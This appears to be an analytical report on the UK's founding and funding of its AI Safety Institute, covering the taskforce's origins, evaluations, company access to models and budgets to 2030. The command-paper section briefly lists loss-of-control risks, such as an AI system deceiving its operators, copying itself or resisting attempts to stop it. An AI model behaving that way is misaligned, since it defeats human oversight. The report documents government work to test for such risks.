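# The UK's decision to found and fund a permanent AI Safety Institute

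## The temporary taskforce and how British public bodies are funded

In October and November 2023, Rishi Sunak's government decided to turn the Frontier AI Taskforce, a temporary unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), into a permanent organisation called the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, and research its risks. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the change put the taskforce "on a permanent footing". According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most tests of the most advanced systems then took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Britain was the first state to set up its own body to do this testing. Ministers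 promised to fund it until the end of the decade, but the British constitution gives governments few ways to commit money seven years ahead, so it is unclear how much the promise was worth.

### From £100 million to a research team

Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in March 2023, in an update of the country's foreign and defence strategy, and announced an initial £100 million for it on 24 April. They called it the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on a huge volume of text, images or other data and usable for many purposes. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for such models and on public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services due within six months. This funding was in addition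 to about £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing capacity. Ministers wrote about economic growth and "sovereign" national capabilities. They treated safety chiefly as a condition of adoption, since businesses and the public would not use systems they did not trust.

The AI Council, an expert committee that advised the government, supported the national capability part. It argued in an April 2023 paper that without action the country risked a technology gap that would become harder to close. By September ministers had settled on three jobs for the taskforce: to build up safety research, to strengthen British AI capability, and to find uses for frontier models in the public sector (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, written statement, 2023).

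Ministers soon began to describe the money as funding for AI safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, on 12 June, Sunak (2023) said that with £100 million for the taskforce Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". This was the same money announced in April, which also covered pilots in public services and support for British AI, so the claim, taken literally, overstates what safety research was going to get.

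Six days later the government named as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised him the same "agility and delegated authority". Because Hogarth had invested in the industry he was about to examine, he agreed to terms that included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

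In its first progress report, of 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as a start-up inside government, but explained in the background notes that it followed the same rules as other government bodies. It was functionally part of DSIT and had no legal existence of its own. The department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, was the Accounting Officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's use of public money. Treasury controls applied as usual, and the taskforce's spending would appear in DSIT's ordinary accounts.

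On the same day, it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. The taskforce kept its other two jobs, though its name no longer suggested them.

Hogarth's main problem was staffing. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join and had three years' experience. The taskforce measured its progress by its staff's combined years of experience, and reported 50 after eleven weeks. In its second progress report, dated 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported 150. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director, keeping his university post, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. The advisory board included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and security officials such as the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence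 agency.

The measure is slightly odd because it rises sharply with each senior recruit and leaves out how many people there are and how much of their time they give. In a written answer from about this period, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, DSIT put the number of researchers at 14. That is respectable for a unit a few months old, and Hogarth said it was not larger because the government could not match what companies paid. To make up the difference, the taskforce signed up eleven outside partners, among them the security firm Trail of Bits, the research organisation RAND and two small specialist groups, ARC Evals and Apollo Research.

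### What an evaluation is and why the state should run one

The researchers had come to run evaluations, which DSIT defines as systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties. DSIT adds that an evaluation is not a pass or fail test. An evaluator gives a system tasks, records what it does and reports the result, and somebody else decides whether that result is acceptable.

In one of the taskforce's early demonstrations, researchers asked a model for advice and varied the cues about the social class of the person asking. The model gave less ambitious advice when the cues pointed to a working-class user. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host at Bletchley Park, described the exercise to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The exercise shows that an evaluation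 may need little apparatus, since researchers can change one thing in the input, keep the rest the same and compare the answers.

Other evaluations give a score that researchers can follow from one generation of models to the next. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives examples from the institute's later work. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, and two years later they completed more than 40 per cent. On apprentice-level hacking and defence tasks, their success rate rose from 9 to 50 per cent over the same period. A minister can see from such scores that last year's assumptions about a model are out of date, but not whether the model is safe.

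Companies already tested their own models, but ministers and officials argued for government testing throughout 2023 by saying that companies should not be "marking their own homework". Clifford gave a more specific reason. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly in-house, which he thought responsible. But OpenAI had no serious rival then. Once it had several, each month of testing would mean a month of lost sales, and he expected very strong pressure to release early.

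He and others also made an argument based on secrecy. A tester needs to know a lot about building biological weapons to find out whether a model would help somebody build one, and companies lack the most sensitive part of that knowledge. The Technology Secretary, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, added that private firms could get into legal trouble for running such tests. Emran Mian, the DSIT official in charge of digital technology, made a third argument to the same committee as Clifford, saying that public money for research would do more good then than later because the science of evaluation was so young.

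The argument from secrecy is the hardest of these to answer, because a charity cannot ask GCHQ what it knows. The homework argument shows only that someone other than the developer should do the testing, and that need not be a state. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, went too far in saying that only the organisations developing AI were testing it for safety. The taskforce had reported in September that ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release.

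State testers shared one weakness with private ones, in that both needed the companies' consent. In his June speech at London Tech Week, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. In September the taskforce described "deep model access" as something the companies had already committed to, but at the end of October it was still working with them to secure it. On 8 November Clifford told the committee that the agreements with the three companies were very complex, full of commercial and security sensitivities, and still under negotiation.

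He also said the government wanted testers to get each model in whatever form the public would get it. If a company offers a chatbot, they would test the chatbot. If customers can train the model further on their own data, testers should be able to do that too, and if the company plans to publish the whole model, they need the whole model. So far the government had not asked the three companies for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a company guards most closely. Under the terms, the companies would not log the testers' questions or use them in future models, which matters when the questions are secret.

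No law stood behind any of this. Five months after the announcement the taskforce had goodwill and a negotiation.

### How money reaches such a unit

The taskforce's funding was similarly uncertain, for reasons that apply to most new initiatives British ministers announce. An announcement like the one of 24 April sets out what ministers intend but does not authorise officials to spend money.

The budget comes from a spending review, in which the Treasury sets how much each department may spend over several years. According to the UK government's *What is a Spending Review?*, departments send their requests to the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the Chancellor's deputy, who assesses them against the government's priorities and negotiates with each Secretary of State before the Chancellor approves the final figures. Day-to-day costs such as salaries (resource spending) and investment (capital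 spending) have separate budgets. The amount a department receives is called its settlement, and its ministers decide how much of that to give each unit within the department. Mian told MPs that the taskforce's £100 million covered "this financial year and the next". These were the last two years of the spending review period then running, so the money would last until March 2025.

Parliament authorises departments' spending each year. Each department publishes an Estimate, its request for the financial year, usually in April or May, and a Supply and Appropriation Act turns these requests into legal authority to spend, typically by mid-July. The *Supply and Appropriation (Main Estimates) Act 2023* covered the taskforce's first year. Towards the end of the year, ministers submit a Supplementary Estimate if they need more money or want to use it differently. MPs hold no formal vote on the spending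 review, according to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*. Backbenchers may propose cutting an Estimate but not raising it, and most Estimates pass without debate.

Parliament has long granted money one year at a time. After the revolution of 1688–89 it legalised a standing army but funded it for only twelve months at a time, and by 1830 it had extended the practice to all civil spending, according to the Hansard Society's *Why does Parliament approve Government spending?* Since the 1860s an explicit rule has allowed departments to use money only in the year for which Parliament granted it. The rule was meant to stop governments from keeping a surplus and later spending it on something MPs had not approved.

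A unit of the taskforce's size is barely visible in DSIT's overall budget. For 2024–25 DSIT asked Parliament for about £606 million in day-to-day spending and £13.8 billion in capital. Even if the taskforce had spent its whole £100 million that year, it would have accounted for only 0.7 per cent of the total. Such a unit is therefore cheap to keep, but its budget is also easy to trim without MPs noticing.

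The last figure in the chain is the outturn, the amount the department actually spent, which it reports in its accounts and the National Audit Office checks. The outturn can differ considerably from the earlier figures. For 2023–24, DSIT's published comparisons imply an original request of £563 million for day-to-day spending and a revised request of £688 million. Figures DSIT reported later imply an outturn of about £634 million. Finding out what became of a ministerial promise requires the outturn, because a minister can keep quoting the announced sum long after the department has spent a different amount.

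In October 2023, the government therefore had no basis for promising money beyond March 2025. The settlement ended that month, Parliament had approved spending only for the current year, and a general election had to take place by January 2025. Whoever won would hold a new spending review and could fund, shrink or close the unit.

An Act of Parliament would have made that harder. In 1932 the Treasury agreed with the Public Accounts Committee that specific statute should normally define a department's continuing functions. Officials call this agreement the concordat, and the Lords Constitution Committee's *The pre-emption of Parliament* quotes its text. Under the current rules, set out in HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026), most significant new policies that ministers intend to last need their own Act before the spending starts. Initiatives of no more than two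 years are exempt. The taskforce, with money for two financial years, would qualify for that exemption, but a permanent institute would not. The rule is somewhat flexible, since ministers can often find the powers they need in older Acts. A later Parliament can repeal any Act, but that takes a bill and a vote, whereas ministers can close a unit that has no statute by their own decision.

A public promise still has some force. Under Treasury rules, announcing a new policy can commit the government to spending, and officials need Treasury consent first if the announcement might limit ministers' later choices. A minister who breaks a promise damages their own reputation, but a minister from another party who never made it risks much less damage.

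On 25 October 2023, the taskforce had a budget that ran for another seventeen months. Sunak was due to speak on AI at the Royal Society the next day.

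## The decision of October and November 2023 to make the taskforce permanent

### From the Royal Society to Bletchley Park

At the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, Sunak announced that Britain would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute". It would test new types of AI for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. He did not say how long it would last or what it would cost. He did not want to rush regulation, so for the time being the state would learn to test the models itself. He gave two reasons for not rushing: he wanted a presumption in favour of innovation, and he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand.

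Four days later, at a programme of public events around the summit, Technology Secretary Donelan said the institute would also research new safety methods for developers to use, and that Britain would share the results with other countries (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*).

The summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The important session for the institute was a smaller one that Sunak chaired on the second day. Clifford described it to MPs a week later, at a hearing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The session included the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and nine companies. Seven of the companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House;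 the other two were the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The organisers left China out of this session. Clifford said that the testing depended on long-standing security co-operation, and that Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West anyway.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called this a "landmark agreement" and said that the British and American decisions to set up safety institutes had made it possible. Some participants had proposed going further. According to the UK government, they agreed to return to "more ambitious policies" at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

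The government launched the institute the same day and confirmed that the taskforce would become it. Its first task was to have tests ready for the powerful models that companies expected to release in 2024, including open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The institute started with two foreign partners. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority would help build tools for evaluating frontier models. The US government had announced the other partner, the US AI Safety Institute, only days before, and on 8 November Mian still described it as an institution that the Americans "may create". The partnership with the US had little content until 1 April 2024, when the two governments signed a memorandum on developing tests together. According to Akin Gump's *US and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024), their plans included a joint exercise on a publicly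 accessible model.

When it launched the institute, the UK government published seventeen statements from foreign governments, companies, universities and trade bodies. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were among those who welcomed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected the institute to promote independent evaluations, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said the science of measuring risks was integral to his company's mission. None of the seven company statements included a promise to hand over a model before release. Mary Ryan of Imperial College London wanted academics, industry and policymakers to combine their expertise, while the trade association techUK warned that the institute would need enough computing power and skilled staff. The German government was more reserved, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

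These statements are weak evidence of what people in the field thought, because ministers chose them. No consumer, labour or civil liberties group was among the seventeen. At the hearing of 8 November, the Labour MP Dawn Butler said some organisations had felt left out of the summit, and asked whether the institute would bring them in. Mian said it would. He thought reporters had "massively oversold" the divide between civil society groups worried about present harms and technical organisations worried about human extinction, and pointed out that the government had published a list of the civil society organisations that attended.

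### What the command paper fixed

DSIT wrote in the command paper it published alongside the summit that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This is a modest aim for a safety institute, because the institute would fulfil it by warning ministers of a danger in good time, even if they then did nothing.

The institute had three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. DSIT included research because evaluations might have fundamental limits. For example, testers can underestimate a system's abilities if they do not find the right way to draw them out. Researchers might also develop ways to check training data for bias, or work on approaches to safer AI that companies were neglecting.

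The third function was meant to make it easier to share information. Developers had no clear channel for telling the government about their systems, and competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what they could tell each other. DSIT thought the institute might serve as a trusted intermediary. The institute would also house the small secretariat for the international report on the state of AI science that Yoshua Bengio had agreed to lead.

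The command paper listed four areas that the first evaluations would probably cover:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help someone commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign, work on biological or chemical threats, or acquire weapons;
- societal impacts, including bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy, psychological effects and damage to trust in democratic institutions;
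- system safety and security, or how easily an attacker can break a system's safeguards or steal the model;
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to stop it.

The second item needs different methods from the others. DSIT expected to study societal harms partly after a system's release, using usage data and incident reports, since some of these harms appear only when many people use the system. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether bias counted as a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it did. He added that governments at the summit held a broad range of views on this and that he expected fierce debate.

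The institute's scope covered both AI safety and AI security. DSIT defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. A terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a weapon would be a safety problem under this definition. AI security had the narrower meaning of protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt them, damage them or steal information about them, such as a spy stealing a chatbot's weights. Ministers used "security" differently when they renamed the institute in 2025. The institute could also examine a narrow system, built for one task, if its potential for harm was high.

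The taskforce's research team and advisory board moved to the institute, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair while DSIT looked for a chief executive. The institute would have priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of public supercomputers. The taskforce's two other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British AI capability, stayed with DSIT's policy teams. The companies had promised the taskforce access, but those promises did not transfer automatically, and DSIT wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

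Splitting the work this way gave the researchers a clearer purpose, but it also meant that the best-known part of the government's AI policy was a body concerned only with risk. Viscount Camrose, a junior minister at DSIT, came close to conceding this when he told a Lords committee that he wished the government could "talk with equal emphasis about safety and innovation", according to UK Parliament's published transcript.

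### Why a tester and not a regulator

DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. Calling a system safe would go beyond what evaluators can know, because they may miss some of what a model can do and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will hold. On releases, DSIT held that developers were responsible for testing their systems and fixing any problems they found. A government that approved a model would also share the blame if the model did harm, though DSIT did not give that as a reason.

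The government kept the institute inside the department mainly for speed. Donelan defended the choice on 13 December, at the second hearing for the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). She expected the next generation of models within six months, whereas a new law took about a year on average. The EU was setting up an AI Office with powers to regulate, but officials in Brussels had told her it would not be fully functional for two to three years. The British institute already had staff who had tested models.

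She argued that a standalone AI regulator would duplicate the work of existing regulators, because companies use AI in every sector. A medicines regulator, for example, already knows how to judge a medicine, whether a person or a machine designed it. This is a good argument about the uses of AI, but it hardly applies to frontier models, because a small regulator for their handful of developers would not have duplicated any existing body's work. Her own officials had made this distinction. Mian told the committee in November that existing regulators could deal with AI in their own fields and that "the gap has been on the safety side". Clifford thought regulators needed new skills more than new powers, with general-purpose AI the one exception.

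The committee's members pressed for a more limited bill, which would require existing regulators to take account of the government's principles for AI, such as safety and fairness. The March 2023 White Paper had said that the government expected to introduce one, but the King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the last legislative programme before the election, did not include it. Clark asked how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that point alone and that every country would have to legislate eventually, but she did not explain what harm the clause would do.

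Stronger options were available at the time. On the last day of the summit, Labour promised that if it won the election it would make companies submit new models for independent safety tests before release (UKTN, 2023). President Biden had gone part of the way on 30 October. His executive order imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). Clark also pointed out in November that the American institute would issue technical guidance to regulators on subjects such as discrimination by algorithms. When Clark asked whether the British one would do the same, Mian said it was "slightly too early" to tell. He suggested that the institute might study whether AI models could destabilise financial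 markets and pass its findings to the regulators concerned. Clark concluded that Britain was already behind. Mian answered, correctly, that it was moving very quickly on frontier safety, but this did not address Clark's question about guidance to regulators.

A moratorium would have been a much bigger step. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Sunak did not discuss the idea in his Royal Society speech, but it conflicted with his presumption in favour of innovation. Britain also could not have imposed a pause on its own, because most of the leading developers were American.

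The government adopted part of the case for an international body. The report that Bengio was to lead was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. Testing stayed with national institutes. Clifford said that UN processes were traditionally slow, and thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime as countries with which it had no broad security co-operation.

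The government chose not to leave the work to universities and companies, although that would have been cheapest. Ministers had already argued against relying on the companies' own tests, and DSIT added that the development of advanced AI was too often out of academics' reach. The department promised to work with both groups and to concentrate on research that they could not or would not do.

A testing body that recruits from the industry and relies on its goodwill may become too close to it. Donelan did not deny that experts in the field would have conflicts of interest. She repeated a saying that everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage. Sarah Munby, DSIT's Permanent Secretary, said she had gone through every line of Hogarth's portfolio with him. He was unpaid, and he was selling the relevant holdings at their value on the day of his appointment, so he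 could not profit from what he learned in the job. DSIT did not plan to publish more about the interests of the institute's leaders than the normal rules for officials and public appointments required. The Labour MP Rebecca Long Bailey said MPs would just have to take Munby's word for it, and Munby replied that this was how the process usually worked in government.

### Whether companies gave access before release

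Everything the institute was meant to do before a model's release depended on the agreement of 2 November. Clifford told the committee on 8 November that the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The next day the government told the Commons that the agreement was "truly a game changer", in a statement that Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces.

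For some months nobody could check whether the promise was being kept. In December Donelan said that the AI Safety Institute had evaluated some older models and that the next generation was not ready. By its third progress report, in February 2024, the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had also begun testing advanced systems before deployment, but did not say whose systems they were.

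In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to a model before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, at the time the most powerful model available to the public. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the Bletchley commitments seemed to have fallen through. The institute's February claim and Politico's report can both be true, since testing one company's models would be enough to make the claim true, but nine companies had made the agreement. When MPs asked Donelan in April which models the institute would test before release, she did not confirm any. The results the institute published in May covered five models that were already public.

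The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May. It praised the institute's researchers and said they had played a decisive part in shaping British policy, although the institute was not a regulator. It said the reported difficulties over access, if real, were a major concern because they would undermine the institute's mission. The committee had not established the facts itself, so it asked the government which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether developers had changed anything as a result or had refused to. It also asked the government to name any company that had denied access and to give the company's reasons.

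Labour won the election in July, so a different government answered the committee in January 2025, fourteen months after Bletchley. It promised to put the institute on a statutory footing but offered much less in answer to the committee's questions about access. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary of the reply, reports that the institute was working with several developers but that many details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, another law firm's summary, reports that the government was still trying to secure agreements for testing both before and after release.

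Access widened later. In October 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan said, in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its foundation, still by voluntary agreement. That total includes models tested only after release. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models that Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests.

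## The funding promise and the money that followed

Access to models depended on the companies, but ministers could decide how much to spend on the institute. DSIT promised the funding in a single paragraph near the end of the November 2023 command paper. The institute would get as much every year until 2030 as the taskforce was due to receive in 2024–25, "subject to it demonstrating the continued requirement for that level of public funds".

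### What the promise was worth

The paragraph gives only two sums: the taskforce's original £100 million and the £20 billion a year that the government was about to spend on all research and development (R&D). To work out what the institute would get each year, a reader has to know how much of the £100 million fell in 2024–25, and DSIT did not say.

The condition required the institute to show that it still needed the money. DSIT did not explain who would judge this, or by what test, though in practice the Treasury would do so at the next spending review. A later government could therefore have halved the budget and still claimed to have kept to the wording. DSIT also made no allowance for inflation, so a fixed annual amount would buy less each year. The money was to come out of the R&D budget, so the institute would have to compete for it with research councils, space programmes and everything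 else funded from there.

The figure usually given for 2024–25 is about £50 million, which matches an even split of the £100 million over two years. It may be wrong, because the taskforce had hardly any researchers in mid-2023 and so could have spent much less than half the money in its first year and planned to spend more in its second.

Ministers had tied the promise to 2024–25, but DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, which compares each R&D body's budget with its spending the year before, leaves that earlier year blank for the institute. The department explains that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", but the institute had opened in November 2023 and had published test results in May 2024. Most likely DSIT gave it a separate line in the R&D figures only in April 2025 and had recorded its earlier spending under another heading.

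If the figure of £50 million a year is right, the promise for the five financial years from 2025–26 to 2029–30 comes to £250 million in cash. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the five payments would be worth about £236 million in 2024–25 prices, falling from £49.0 million for the first to £45.3 million for the fifth. To keep their full value, the government would have had to pay about £265 million.

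### The 2024 Budgets and the 2025 spending review

In March 2024, the Conservative government's announcement *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* gave an update on the institute's progress in testing models. It also included £50 million over five years for a different body, the Alan Turing Institute, which does research on AI and data science. In October, the new Labour government's first Budget confirmed DSIT's settlement for 2025–26. DSIT's later list of what that Budget had announced for the department includes a data library, broadband and a medicines manufacturing fund, but not AISI.

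For 2025–26, the first year after the £100 million ran out, DSIT allocated the institute £66 million with little ceremony, describing it as "continued investment".

The longer settlement came in June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that DSIT would get £2 billion to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for the institute. On 30 October, DSIT (2025) published its R&D plans to 2029–30, which gave the institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The £240 million therefore covers the four years from 2026–27.

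Towards the end of 2025–26 the department raised that year's figure by £3 million, to £69.0 million. This brought five years of funding to £309 million, compared with the £250 million promised. Adjusted for 2 per cent annual inflation, the totals are about £292 million and £236 million. On either measure, Labour planned to spend nearly a quarter more than Sunak's government had promised.

Whether the promise was met in cash terms depends on the unconfirmed £50 million. The £309 million works out at just under £62 million a year, so the promise was met if the taskforce's 2024–25 funding was below that. I think it probably was, but nothing DSIT has published settles it.

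AISI's budget was due to fall by 13 per cent in cash, from £69 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2026–27, and then stay flat until 2029–30. With 2 per cent inflation, it would buy about a fifth less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. DSIT said in a footnote that the money was meant "to maintain current operations". Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's table, only AISI and the British contribution to EU research programmes were due to receive less in 2029–30 than in 2025–26. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, was due to go from £184 million to £400 million.

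The department as a whole was not short of capital either. For 2026–27 DSIT asked Parliament for a capital budget, which includes R&D, 5 per cent larger than the year before.

DSIT called even these figures a guide and said it would move money between years, and away from investments that were not delivering what it expected. This gives the department much the same freedom as the condition in the command paper did, but now across all its R&D programmes.

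The institute's actual spending is harder to find. In its accounts for 2025–26, published in July 2026, DSIT (2026) repeated the £240 million for the next four years, but its table of spending by main area has no line for AISI. The closest available figure is therefore the revised budget of £69.0 million. DSIT spent 99 per cent of its whole capital budget that year, but this is only weak evidence that the institute spent its own budget, because an underspend of several million pounds would not be visible in a total of £14 billion. Some of the money appears to have gone on hiring. According to the accounts, the institute had more than 100 technical staff, up from 23 technical researchers in February 2024.

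### The additional £120 million

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute to pay for testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money was part of a package of about £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). On Budget day, Koopman's City AM report, *Budget 2026* (2026), put the package at more than £700 million and listed the same £120 million for the institute among the measures from the Chancellor, John Healey.

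Its timetable is unclear. The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, although in the same announcement it priced research on AI and jobs at £10 million per year. The difference matters a great deal:

- Over the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it would add £40 million a year and raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million.
- Over all four years of the existing settlement, starting in 2026–27, it would add £30 million a year.
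- Over ten years it would add only £12 million a year, a little more than is needed to undo the cut from £69 million.

If the institute receives all of it by March 2030, its funding for the five years will total £429 million, about 70 per cent more than it would have received at the £50 million a year promised in 2023. That would also end the decline in funding set out in the 2025 plans.

HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) confirms another spending review in 2027. Ministers may then set new budgets for the later years, which could make it impossible to separate the extra £120 million from what the institute would have received anyway.

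The institute's share of the October package was about a sixth. A new biosecurity initiative got £165 million, a centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure got £70 million, and a cyber defence programme got £60 million. According to Koopman, Healey also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Loss of control had been one of the institute's four original subjects for testing. By 2026 the institute was one of several bodies the government was paying to deal with risks from AI.

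The table below separates what ministers promised from what DSIT budgeted and spent.

| Date | Status | Sum | Years covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Promise | £100 million for the taskforce, including its work outside safety | 2023–24 and 2024–25 | UK government |
| November 2023 | Conditional promise | The 2024–25 amount every year, perhaps £50 million | To the end of the decade | DSIT |
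| October 2024 | Settlement for the whole department | AISI absent from DSIT's list of announcements | 2025–26 | DSIT |
| June 2025 | Settlement | £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Civil Service World |
| October 2025 | Department's plan | £66 million, then £60 million a year | 2025–26 to 2029–30 | DSIT |
| Early 2026 | Revised budget | £69.0 million | 2025–26 | DSIT |
| July 2026 | Outturn | No AISI line in the table of main spending areas | 2025–26 | DSIT |
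| October 2026 | Promise, repeated in the Budget package | Additional £120 million | Not stated | HM Treasury |

### Computing time and grants

The command paper also promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, the public supercomputer network that was to include Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute can test a company's model through the company's own systems, but it needs its own computing power to run openly published models at scale or test new safety methods. DSIT did not say how much computing time this priority would provide, so its monetary value cannot be calculated.

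In August 2024 the new government shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh and a £500 million expansion of the AI Research Resource, saying that its predecessor had announced the projects without funding them. The institute kept its access because Isambard-AI belonged to the first stage of the network, which went ahead. But the network in which it had priority was much smaller than ministers had been planning.

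Ministers largely reversed the decision within a year. The June 2025 spending review included up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer, and Isambard-AI opened that July. DSIT says the government has also committed £1 billion to making the AI Research Resource twenty times larger. But the department's AI group underspent by £21.3 million in 2025–26, about a third of the institute's annual budget, because of what is called "the supercomputer project" in the accounts.

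Some of the institute's money goes to outside researchers. In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund for work on problems such as the misuse of AI and human oversight of autonomous systems. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that the fund was worth £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. Researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, and DSIT said it would favour work that would not happen without the grant.

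The Alignment Project is larger. It funds research on making AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend. The minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in March 2026, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that it was distributing up to £27 million. He described it as a funding consortium, so part of that money comes from other organisations. Even if the institute paid for all of it, the two schemes together would cost £32 million, about a tenth of the £309 million planned for the five years. Most of the budget therefore stays with the institute for its own staff, testing and other costs.

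### Whether Britain spends more than any other country

DSIT wrote in the command paper that with the initial £100 million Britain was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". Like Sunak's similar claim in June 2023, this counted the whole £100 million as safety money, although not all of it was.

Britain nevertheless gave its institute much more money than the other governments that set up similar ones. In March 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million (about £8 million) for the American institute in that year's budget. If the British institute had £50 million in 2024–25, it had roughly six times as much. Canada announced C$50 million for its institute in 2024, spread over five years.

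The British lead was probably still large in 2026. Excluding any of the additional £120 million, the £60 million planned for 2026–27 is worth about $80 million at the exchange rate Reuters used in October, or eight times the American institute's 2024 allowance.

The command paper's claim was broader, however, and covered all of a country's funding for AI safety. American science and defence agencies also pay for research on making AI reliable and secure, from other budgets. Whether Britain comes first therefore depends on how much of this research counts as AI safety, which DSIT did not address when it made the claim. I would accept the claim for government testing institutes but treat it as unproven for AI safety as a whole.

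The companies whose models the institute tests spend far more than it does. Reuters reported that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025. That is about £9 billion, or 130 times the institute's budget for 2025–26, though most of Anthropic's spending has nothing to do with safety.

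## The 2025 change of name and the question of how permanent the institute is

### Labour's plans for a law

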